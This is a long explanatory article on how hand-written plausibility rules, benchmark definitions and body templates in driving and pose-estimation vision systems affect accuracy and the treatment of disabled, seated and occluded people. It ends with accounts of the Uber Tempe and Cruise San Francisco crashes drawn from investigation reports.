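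Equal penalties ignore how reliable each label is, so the team tried weighting each change by the model's average precision on that label (how well it usually does there), and then by that precision times its confidence in the case at hand. This weighting can change which type of road user the system reports. In an invented example, the model is 90% confident of "braking", with an average precision of 0.6, so deleting that label carries a penalty of 0.54. It is 60% confident of "cyclist", also with a precision of 0.6, so deleting that label carries a penalty of 0.36. It gives "motorbike" a score of 0.4, with a precision of 0.2, so adding that label carries a penalty of 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12. Replacing "cyclist" with "motorbike" therefore has a total penalty of 0.48, which is lower than the penalty for deleting "braking", so the system relabels a cyclist as a motorcyclist. Weighting by reliability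 gives the smallest penalties for overwriting the labels a model handles worst, which are often the labels with the fewest examples.

### What happened to accuracy

Before any correction, more than 90% of the six models' predictions broke at least one rule at every confidence threshold the team used. All six models sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green. But the 90% figure probably overstates how often predictions were contradictory, because many of those that broke a rule may have had no labels. A box with no labels breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require an agent and a location, and the average prediction broke about two. The share of predictions that broke a rule also rose to 99% at the strictest threshold, where the fewest labels survive.

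The table gives accuracy as mean average precision, the score out of 100 from the previous section. Each corrected figure comes from the setting that worked best.

| Model | No rules | Fewest labels changed | Changes weighted by reliability and confidence | Best combination of loss and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 28.16 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
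| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.98 |

Changing the fewest labels needed to satisfy the rules made all six models slightly worse, even though the true labels never break a rule. This happened because a broken rule shows that the output is wrong but not which label to change. If a model labels a red light both red and green, deleting either label satisfies the rule, but deleting "red" leaves the light labelled green. Weighting the changes avoided the loss but barely improved the models.

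The best overall result was 31.81, up from 30.78. Nearly all of that gain came from training, since the same model had already reached 31.78 with the constrained loss alone. Correcting the output then made it follow the rules without reducing accuracy.

These scores also cannot measure the harm a false rule does. The last step of rule-writing used the labels of the whole dataset, including the videos the team later used for testing. As a result, no box in the test has ground-truth labels that break a rule. For example, a cyclist who really brakes appears in the test as not braking. This makes the measured false-flag rate zero by construction.

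The same problem affects a follow-up on scarce data, *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2023), which found that the constrained loss helped most when the model was trained on few labels. With 20% of the labelled data, the best version raised the score from 26.81 to 30.76. With all the data, the best gain was about one point, and two of the three formulas made the model slightly worse. It makes sense that written knowledge helps more when examples are few, but these rules had already passed a check against all the labels, including the 80% withheld from the model. A team that had only those few labels could not check its rules as well, and would depend on them more.

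Constrained loss is still in use. A 2025 survey of automated driving, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, includes a detector built on it.

### Rules from a language model

Writing such a list takes an expert, so Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tried having language models write it. They gave the models written descriptions of 18 tasks, including ROAD-R, and asked for the rules as logical formulas. They then built the formulas into a final network layer that gives every forbidden combination a probability of exactly zero. They point out that if a rule wrongly excludes a valid case, the system can never predict that case, however clear the image is.

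On ROAD-R, the expert rules gave an F1 score of 0.31 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false labels). Rules from the strongest of the three language models tested scored 0.09 lower, and the other two models produced nothing usable. The generated rules may not have caused the drop, because the score also fell by 0.09 on a logic puzzle in the same test, where the model's rules were equivalent to the experts'.

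Two other tasks are more informative. On one, a small model wrote rules so strict that they allowed only 2% of the valid answers, and the score fell by 0.11. On the other, the generated rules allowed 75% more answers than they should have, and the score fell by at most 0.03. The second system could still learn from examples to avoid the surplus answers, but the first could not learn to give answers that its rules excluded. These are only two cases, but they favour leaving out a doubtful rule.

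### Reading the road from other cars

ROAD-R's rules check a system's labels only against one another. Kimbrell and colleagues, whose obstacle rule the first section described, use the behavior of nearby cars as outside evidence. Their program infers that the light facing its own car is red if a group of cars is moving across the junction ahead or the car in front has stopped at the light. If the camera's light detector gives a result that conflicts with this inference, the rules override it. The team note that a future version could instead issue a warning or run the detector again.

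They tested the system in a driving simulator, first with the rules always on. Across eight recordings, red-light detection accuracy rose by 5 to 56 percentage points, from 26% to 81% in the best case and from 35% to 41% in the worst. The detector's accuracy was low without the rules, partly because the team had added bad weather. The combined system still made many false reports. In one recording, 46% of the red lights it reported were not red, compared with 70% for the detector alone.

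For obstacles, the always-on rules scored 100% in all four recordings, while the detector alone scored between 23% and 93%. The obstacle was a stopped vehicle that traffic often hid from the camera, and the rules cleverly inferred its presence from other cars' lane changes. But every frame contained an obstruction, with cars changing lanes around it. A program that always answered "obstacle" would also have scored 100%, so the test could not show whether the rules raise false alarms.

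In a second set of tests, the program consulted the rules only when the detector's estimated uncertainty passed a threshold. The team added noise to the light detector to make it less sure of itself. Accuracy on red lights rose in all four towns:

| Simulated town | Detector alone | With rules when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 64% | 96% |
| Town 2 | 61% | 83% |
| Town 3 | 62% | 84% |
| Town 5 | 79% | 94% |

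With the threshold in place, at least 96% of the reported red lights were actually red. These recordings differ from the earlier ones, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show that the threshold reduced the false reports. The threshold is still a sensible precaution because it keeps the rules from overruling a detector that has a clear view of something unusual, but it also means the rules no longer catch the detector's confident mistakes.

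The animal test from the first section belongs to this set. Most of its frames contained no animal, so false alarms were possible, but the system raised none. Because animals were rare, finding about three in ten of them increased overall accuracy by only two points, from 93% to 95% in one town and from 94% to 96% in the other.

### When the group is wrong

The argument for trusting other cars is that a whole stream of them is unlikely to be running a red light. But the program treats any two cars as a group if they begin the same manoeuvre close together within 20 seconds.

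Two late drivers who cross after their own light has changed, a police officer who waves traffic through, or a funeral procession could therefore cause the program to misread a green light as red. The rule about the car in front also has exceptions, because a driver may stop at a green light to let an ambulance pass, or may have broken down. A 20-second window could also include cars that crossed before the light changed. When the team scored the rules in isolation, they left out the first few frames after a change from red to green to give the cars time to form a new pattern, but a real car has to drive during that time too.

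The obstacle rule makes an exception for junctions, but not for drivers who change lanes before a motorway exit or to give a cyclist room, and two such cars are enough to trigger the rule. An engineer can add these exceptions once somebody has thought of them. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Kimbrell, 2025) gives a simpler version of the red-light rule with no exceptions, in which a group crossing the junction ahead always means that the detector has missed a red light.

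Most of these mistakes would make the car too cautious, so that it waits at a green light or slows down for no reason. This is usually a nuisance but sometimes dangerous, for instance when another driver is following too closely. The rules here mostly add a warning that the camera missed, whereas ROAD-R's corrections can remove a true label.

Kimbrell and colleagues explain the approach with the example of a driver who sees what looks like a stop sign but decides it probably isn't one, because a group of vehicles ahead is not stopping for it. They did not test such a rule. If two vehicles counted as a group, two careless drivers would be enough to make the system dismiss a real stop sign.

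## Hidden, seated and limb-different people in computer vision

The rules in the last two sections check a system's output while it runs. Other written specifications apply earlier, when researchers decide which people in a test video count towards a detector's score and which body parts a label can describe. These specifications leave some people out of the test and give others a wrist or a foot they do not have, and they produce no flags for anyone to review.

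### The "reasonable" pedestrian

Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), built the Caltech benchmark from video shot from a car in Los Angeles traffic. Annotators labelled about 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 people. When something hid part of a person, they drew one box around the whole body, estimating the hidden part, and another around the part they could see. A person's visibility is the visible area divided by the whole area.

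Researchers typically report a detector's error on a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians. *Coupled Network for Robust Pedestrian Detection with Gated Multi-Layer Feature Extraction* (2019) defines this subset for Caltech as people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *CityPersons* (2017), a benchmark of 5,000 street images from German cities, uses the same visibility limit, and its scoring ignores anyone under 50 pixels tall, according to *NMS by Representative Region* (2020).

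Some height limit makes sense, because a detector should not lose points for missing people whom humans can barely see. But Dollár and colleagues found that annotators had trouble only with people under 30 pixels tall. The median height in their data was 48 pixels, so a limit of 50 excludes more than half of the boxes, even before any are excluded for poor visibility.

A minimum height in pixels also excludes short and seated people at distances where it includes standing adults. With the Caltech camera, a person H metres tall who is d metres away appears about 1000 × H/d pixels tall. A standing adult of 1.8 metres reaches 50 pixels at 36 metres, which is 2.4 seconds away at 55 km/h. A wheelchair user whose head is 1.3 metres above the ground reaches 50 pixels only at 26 metres, or 1.7 seconds. The benchmark never tests whether a detector can find the wheelchair user sooner.

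The standard *CityPersons* score also leaves out people who are not walking, running or standing. About 5% of the roughly 35,000 people in the dataset are sitting, and 10% are riding something. The scoring code ignores both groups, along with people in unusual postures, so detecting or missing them does not change a detector's score. This is more lenient than counting a correctly detected seated person as a false alarm, but it means the published error rate does not reflect how well detectors find the roughly 1,750 seated people, presumably including any wheelchair users.

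The visibility limit excludes many more. In CityPersons, the two most common patterns of occlusion cover 55.9% of pedestrians and roughly make up the "reasonable" subset, so about 44% fall outside it. Shao and colleagues report that 29% of the people in CityPersons are more than 70% hidden.

Many papers report a separate error rate for heavy occlusion, but they define the term differently, so their results can describe different groups of people. *Beta R-CNN* (2022) includes everyone who is at most 65% visible. *NMS by Representative Region* includes only people who are between 20% and 65% visible, so someone with just a head showing above a parked car may appear in neither of its two subsets. Shao and colleagues count only people who are less than 30% visible as heavily occluded.

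The choice of subset also affects which detector scores best. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018), a survey, reports errors of 8.1%, 8.5% and 12.1% for three detectors on the "reasonable" subset of EuroCity Persons, a benchmark from 31 European cities. It also reports that the ranking changes on subsets of small or heavily hidden people. A company that chooses a detector by its score on the "reasonable" subset may not get the best one for detecting people behind parked cars.

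### Hidden legs

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) used the same European footage to test which parts of the body matter most to detection. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, all more than 60 pixels tall. Annotators had marked 17 joints and facial points on each person and noted which were hidden. Their fairness measure, the equal opportunity difference, is one group's miss rate minus another's. If a detector misses 30% of people with a hidden ankle and 10% of people with a visible one, the difference is 20 percentage points.

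The table gives results for detections with a confidence score of at least 0.25. The last three columns show, in percentage points, how much higher the miss rate is when that body part is hidden.

| Detector | All pedestrians missed | Left ankle hidden | Left elbow hidden | Nose hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | +6.4 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | +11.7 | +8.2 | +4.2 |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | +32.9 | +16.2 | +5.6 |
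| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | +32.7 | +16.8 | +5.6 |
| YOLOv12-S, trained further on pedestrians | 22.9% | +20.9 | +12.3 | +3.7 |
| CSP | 25.1% | +16.8 | +12.2 | +2.8 |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | +28.7 | +15.6 | +4.4 |
| MGAN | 41.9% | +31.8 | +16.7 | +4.7 |

Hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points across all eight detectors, compared with 12.2 for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. The study's two measures of each gap together imply that YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, missed about 7% of people whose left ankle was visible and 40% of people whose left ankle was hidden. The implied rates for Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, were about 3% and 10%.

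Pedestrians' legs are often hidden in traffic. Dollár and colleagues found that when something partly hides a pedestrian, it usually hides the lower body, especially the feet, because most obstacles stand on the ground.

The comparison with the head needs care because Khoshkdahan and colleagues count a joint as hidden even when the person's own body hides it. A pedestrian who faces away from the camera therefore has a hidden nose while standing in full view. A hidden ankle more often means that a car or another person is in the way, and then much of the body is probably hidden too. The study does not separate the effect of a hidden ankle from the effect of seeing less of the person.

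Much of the gap depends on the minimum confidence score, which an engineer sets by hand. With no minimum, YOLOv12-X missed only 5.5% of all pedestrians, and the gap for a hidden left ankle was 12.4 points. A minimum of 0.25 raised these figures to 18.9% and 32.9 points, because it often removed half-hidden people whom the detector had found but given a low score. The minimum also removes a great many boxes with nobody in them, so engineers can't just drop it, but they could check which people it removes before they choose it.

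To compare standing with walking pedestrians, the study's researchers classed a person's legs as "non-aligned" if either knee appeared bent by more than 12 degrees or the legs were clearly apart, and took this as a sign of walking. A wheelchair user seen from the side has knees bent at about 90 degrees, so the rule would class them as walking even when they are waiting at the kerb. The detectors' miss rate was on average 6.8 points higher for people with aligned legs than for the others. This result holds for leg positions, but is less certain for people standing still.

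### Seventeen points for every body

Pose estimation means locating a person's joints in an image. Many systems use the format of COCO, a large set of photographs from Microsoft. The format lists 17 points: the nose, and the left and right eye, ear, shoulder, elbow, wrist, hip, knee and ankle. Each point has a position and a flag, which is 0 if the point has no label, 1 if it is hidden but the annotator can place it, and 2 if it is visible.

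None of these values means that the wrist does not exist. If a man's arm ends below the elbow, an annotator can leave the wrist unlabelled, but then the man's record looks the same as that of someone whose hand is outside the photograph. If he wears a prosthetic arm, the annotator can mark a point on the device and record it as an ordinary wrist. The standard COCO score skips unlabelled points, so it does not penalise a model for predicting a wrist beyond the end of his arm.

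The template works as a hard rule that every person has two wrists, because the format has no place to record an exception. The shortage of disabled people in training photographs is a separate cause of error, but adding more photographs of them would not help much if annotators still had to use the same format.

### Synthetic wheelchair users

In *WheelPose*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) addressed the shortage of photographs of wheelchair users and kept the 17 points. They took 200 short sequences of human movement, half from motion capture and half from a program that generates movement from text, and fixed the legs to a model of a wheelchair. A game engine rendered these figures with varied bodies, clothes, lighting and backgrounds, producing 70,000 images for each version of the data set. The team further trained an existing model on these images and tested it on 2,464 real pictures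 of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos.

| Training | Finding the person | Placing the joints |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.2 | 63.1 |
| Further training on synthetic people without wheelchairs | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Further training on WheelPose images | 69.5 | 67.9 |

Both columns show average precision out of 100. Synthetic images of people without wheelchairs made the model worse, so adding computer-generated pictures does not by itself explain the gain. Most of the improvement was in detecting that a person was present. The detection score for people who took up a medium-sized area of the picture rose from 3 to 60. The model became much better at finding ankles, but the share of hips it located fell by 19%, probably because the wheelchair hides them.

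Thirteen wheelchair users, all with spinal cord injuries, rated how easily and how often they made each movement. Removing the lowest-rated 10% of the text-generated movements gave slightly better results than removing a random 10%, by 0.4 points for finding people and 0.3 for placing joints. This filter is itself a plausibility rule, based on the experience of a small group with one kind of condition. Two participants with injuries high in the spine found more of the movements difficult than most others did. The filter may suit the group on average but still remove movements that are routine for a wheelchair user with a different disability.

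Huang and colleagues state that their method assumes a person has four limbs. When they tried the improved model on wheelchair users without legs, it predicted legs where a seated person's legs would usually be. The original model had tended to label parts of the wheelchair as legs. The improved model also detected people in empty wheelchairs. Training on better data had led it to predict the typical appearance of a wheelchair user, even when the legs or the whole person were absent.

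The team also asked two wheelchair users with artificial legs what kind of skeleton they would want. Both wanted one that matched their own amputation. One thought the skeleton should adapt to include the artificial part, while the other wanted a setting that let users choose. A fixed template cannot satisfy both, but adding one question to a form could.

### Telling a missing limb from a hidden one

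Cho, Choi and Choi (2025), in *AJAHR*, changed the description of the body itself. Their system estimates a person's three-dimensional shape from a single photograph using SMPL, a standard body model with 24 joints and a surface of 6,890 points. SMPL has no setting for a missing arm, so the team found one in its arithmetic. In simplified form, a joint at position j moves a surface point v to

v′ = j + R(v − j)

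where R is a 3 × 3 matrix that describes the joint's rotation. If R is all zeros, v′ equals j for every v, and everything beyond the joint collapses into a single point. Setting the knee and all the joints below it to zero therefore gives a leg that ends at the knee. No real rotation has such a matrix, so the exception cannot be confused with an ordinary pose.

The team generated a million synthetic images of people with amputations at 12 places, three on each limb. They also trained a classifier to decide whether each limb is intact and, if not, where it ends. On real images of amputees, some of them partly synthesized, their system's average error in joint position was 129 millimetres, compared with 146 for TokenHMR, the system they had started from. On a standard set of images of people without amputations, the error was 72 millimetres compared with 73. The results for the body surface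 were less clear, because an older system, HMR2.0, did better on the amputee images.

For the amputee comparison, the team gave every system the correct set of missing body parts and removed those parts before measuring. The 129-millimetre figure therefore measures how well the system places the rest of the body, not whether it can tell that a limb is missing.

On synthetic amputees, the classifier found 92% of the amputations, but only 76% of the amputations it reported were correct. On separate images of people partly hidden by objects, it was right 95.6% of the time. If none of those people had an amputation, as the purpose of the test suggests, the other 4.4% were people with a hidden limb that the classifier mistook for a missing one.

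Suppose that the classifier runs on 100,000 partly hidden people, of whom 500 have lost a limb (an invented figure). At these rates, it finds 461 of the 500 and wrongly reports an amputation for about 4,380 of the others, so fewer than one report in ten is correct. The system then sets the reported limb to zero, so each false report removes a real arm or leg from the reconstruction. A template that gives everybody four limbs would be wrong about only the 500, far fewer people than one that allows for missing limbs but relies on the system to guess who has them. Asking the user, as participants in WheelPose suggested, would avoid both kinds of error in an exercise app, but this isn't possible when a car's vision system detects a pedestrian.

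Cho and colleagues also note that the system handles only amputations at a joint of the body model, so it cannot represent a leg that ends halfway down the shin or a hand with two fingers missing. The data include no prostheses. They cite earlier work that automatically corrected the person's body before analysis, reconstructing prosthetic limbs as intact ones so that an ordinary pose estimator would work.

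### ProPose and its rule of one end state

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with prostheses directly in *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*. Their data set, ProPose, published that August, keeps the 17 COCO keypoints and adds eight for the ends of residual limbs and six for heels, toes and fingertips. It also labels each limb joint as biological, prosthetic or absent. An absent joint has no position, but annotators mark it as visible if they can plainly see that the limb ends. A prosthetic arm can have an absent wrist followed by prosthetic fingertips.

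The team started from an earlier collection, LDPose, which records where residual limbs end but not the devices people wear on them. When they labelled those images in the new format, prosthetic elbows made up 0.19% of all elbow labels. They searched the web and found only 1,807 more usable photographs. They kept 437 of these for the test set, which contains only real photographs, and used an image-editing model to turn the rest into new pictures with different poses. Of the new pictures, 9,558 passed inspection. The share of prosthetic elbows rose to 5.81%, and the share of prosthetic wrists rose from 1.00% to 8.63%.

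Accuracy on the test set varied widely between models, even though the team had trained all of them on the new data:

| Model | All joint types | Biological | Prosthetic | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YoloxPose-T (weakest) | 82.9% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 27.7% |
| YoloxPose-L | 89.0% | 92.6% | 69.4% | 56.6% |
| RTMPose-T | 93.8% | 96.3% | 75.3% | 72.4% |
| ViTPose-L (strongest) | 97.0% | 98.2% | 92.3% | 85.9% |

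YoloxPose-T classifies 83% of joints correctly overall but identifies barely a quarter of the absent ones. Ordinary cases dominate the average, as in the worked example with 100,000 records. A buyer who saw only the first column could easily choose a model that marks missing limbs as present for most amputees.

Qi and colleagues also wrote a new rule. In their words, each limb branch "admits only one anatomically valid terminal state". If a forearm ends in a stump, the same arm cannot also have a biological wrist. During training, the model pays a penalty of −ln P, where

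P = e^(s/0.2) / (e^(s/0.2) + Σ e^(w/0.2))

Here s is the model's score for the stump, and the sum runs over the scores w of all the biological joints that the stump rules out. If the stump scores 0.8 and an impossible wrist scores 0.6, P is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the wrist's score falls to 0.2, the penalty drops to 0.05.

In the strongest model, the rule raised accuracy on the ends of residual limbs from 81.1% to 86.9% and on absent joints from 84.6% to 85.6%, while accuracy on biological joints fell by 0.4 points. The rule is soft, since its penalty has a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for position errors, and like ROAD-R's constrained loss it applies only during training.

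Still, the rule describes amputation, and the paper explains its examples in those terms. Some people are born with a hand close to the shoulder and little or no arm between them. The format can record this because each joint has its own type, so an annotator can mark the elbow as absent and the wrist and fingertips as biological. The penalty would not apply, because there is no stump. However, a model that has seen few or no such arms may well get them wrong.

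Other bodies fit less well. Some children are born with a short forearm that ends in small finger buds. An annotator could reasonably mark both a residual end and biological fingertips, and the rule would then train the model to lower its confidence in one of two correct labels. In rotationplasty, surgeons remove the middle of a leg, usually because of bone cancer, and reattach the lower part backwards so that the ankle can work as a knee inside a prosthesis. The patient then has a biological heel at knee height and a prosthetic heel on the ground. ProPose allows only one heel per leg, so the annotator has to leave one out.

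For quality control, the team had three annotators inspect every generated image and discard those with visual faults or "kinematic implausibility", such as impossible joint angles. This removed about 10,000 images. They were all AI-generated, so the checks excluded no real people, and image generators often produce malformed limbs. But the remaining images show only movements that the three annotators thought possible. Someone with very flexible joints could make movements that the annotators would have rejected.

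A smaller exclusion may matter more because it also covered real photographs. Two biomechanics experts labelled each image independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The team discarded the samples that stayed ambiguous, about one in 500. Some of these were probably just poor pictures, but experts are also likely to disagree about a body that the format cannot describe. Discarding those images removes the best evidence that the format needs another category. The team could have kept all the ambiguous images in a separate file with almost no effort.

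### The woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards

*Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for an American disability rights group, recounts an often-repeated story about disabled people and driverless cars. A researcher tested a driving model with images of a friend who uses her feet to push her wheelchair backwards. The model did not recognize her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the junction, where it would have hit her.

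The account seems to come from Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design. Moura's references include her October 2018 essay "Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better", about plans for a high-tech district in Toronto.

Moura presents the story as anecdotal evidence, and it should be treated as such, because the brief does not name the model or give the number of images, and it mentions no comparison with people who push their wheelchairs forwards. The story illustrates a gap in what a model had learned, as do the animals that the simulator's detector missed, since nobody had written a rule that wheelchairs travel in the direction they face.

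Explicit design choices could exclude the same woman from the data meant to close that gap. When Huang and colleagues selected motion-capture sequences for WheelPose, they filtered out those with a lot of leg movement or travel from place to place. They also fixed each figure's feet to the footrest and let the leg joints vary by at most 10 degrees, so none of the 70,000 images could show someone who gets around by pushing against the ground with her feet.

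## Two driverless-car crashes that broke the design's assumptions

Gaps in what a model had learned and choices that engineers had written down both contributed to each of two crashes on American streets. Investigators published enough about the software to tell some of the causes apart.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no marked pedestrian crossing. A Volvo that Uber was testing as a driverless car approached at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Software was driving, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

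The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, spent 20 months on the case. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail.

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software assigned each detected object a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and then predicted its path.

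| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
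| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path | Steering plan no longer works; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Same | Delay ends; alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

Herzberg was walking from left to right, but 1.5 seconds before impact the software treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, into her path.

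### Goals, lost histories and a one-second delay

The software gave most classes of object what the NTSB calls a goal, an assumption about where the object is heading. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians had a goal only near a crosswalk. The software could still predict from a pedestrian's speed and direction that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

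The class mattered even more because the software stopped using an object's past positions whenever its class changed. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers 5.7 metres in the 4.1 seconds between the first detection and the steering plan, which is more than the width of a lane on that road. Her past positions would have shown that she was crossing, but the software started afresh at least six times. Like the rule that a car must not turn into a truck between video frames, this design choice relied on objects keeping their class, but a detector often changes its label for an object that hasn't changed.

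The software had no class for a person on foot with a bicycle, but the NTSB does not say that the bicycle caused the misclassification, and the first of the changing labels were "vehicle" and "other". The "bicycle" label more clearly affected the predicted path. At 2.5 seconds, the software predicted that a bicycle in the left lane would follow that lane, so her predicted path ran alongside the car and not in front of it.

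The NTSB gives two accounts of why the software never recognized her as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to cross there. The second account fits better with the description of how the software predicted paths for pedestrians away from crosswalks. If it is right, the wrong labels came from a failure of perception, and the software then predicted the wrong paths by applying its written assumptions to those labels.

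People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of the block. The company trained its operators on a closed course with motorized dummies that did so, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The ROAD-R team, by contrast, left out the rule that pedestrians should cross at crossings, because people break it.

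The third design choice, called action suppression, delayed braking. The software declared an emergency when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If it could then avoid the collision within those limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

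Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms that would make the car brake or swerve violently. Action suppression is therefore a plausibility rule about the software's own output, based on the assumption that a sudden demand for extreme braking may well be a mistake. The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these, if any, followed a false alarm.

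But the delay began only when avoiding the collision already required more braking than the software allowed, and by the time the delay ended, a real obstacle would be a second closer. The car could then brake hard only if the obstacle had moved or the software had changed its estimate, so if a real emergency persisted, the rule practically guaranteed that the car would not brake hard.

The software's limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, suggests that braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Most of that time would have passed before the car braked hard, because the software limited how quickly braking could build up. With the higher limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over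 20 mph.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she spent about a third of the time looking down. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. In a test at the site four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

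Uber's managers had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. They had cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn and rarely checked the video from inside the cars. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off during tests because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

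Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators, a top speed of 25 mph and Volvo's braking system switched on. By then it had changed all three design choices. The software now allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and it kept an object's history when the object was reclassified. It braked without the delay, even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and it could increase braking four times as fast.

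When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its newer software, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation cannot show how much each correction contributed. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the delay. This suggests that the delay had done little to prevent false braking, though the cars were tested on a slow loop near the company's headquarters, which is an easy test.

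### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a San Francisco street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in the road with oncoming traffic blocking her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of an empty driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath, injuring her further.

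Cruise (2024) published an outside review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an engineering annex by the consultancy Exponent. Cruise had hired both firms. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that the annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reaches more critical conclusions from the same material.

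Cruise's car had been tracking the woman for more than 35 seconds. While she was crossing the car's lane, it sped up by about 8 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. In this case, a simple written rule to slow down might have helped, since a slower car would have been further back when she fell.

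About 4.8 seconds before the driverless car hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software considered only whether either would get in the car's way. After the Nissan hit her, the car tracked her only intermittently. It sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before it hit her, when it detected something unidentified in its path.

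Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with the annex's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the car's impact would have been early enough, since the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before that impact. Koopman also concludes that the car could have stopped in time.

Exponent's case is stronger for human drivers. It cites studies in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expected, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. By those figures, even an attentive operator in Tempe could not have counted on responding within Uber's one-second delay, which began without a warning.

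### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

Under the rule described in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a car that had been in a collision would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The software located the impact using its record of where nearby objects had been just beforehand. The woman was low on the ground and close to the bumper, where the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view, so the lidar detected only her raised leg, which was bent outwards towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It treated this as less severe than a frontal impact and triggered an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre to the edge of the road, instead of an emergency stop.

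The car was already in the outermost lane, so even under this rule it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

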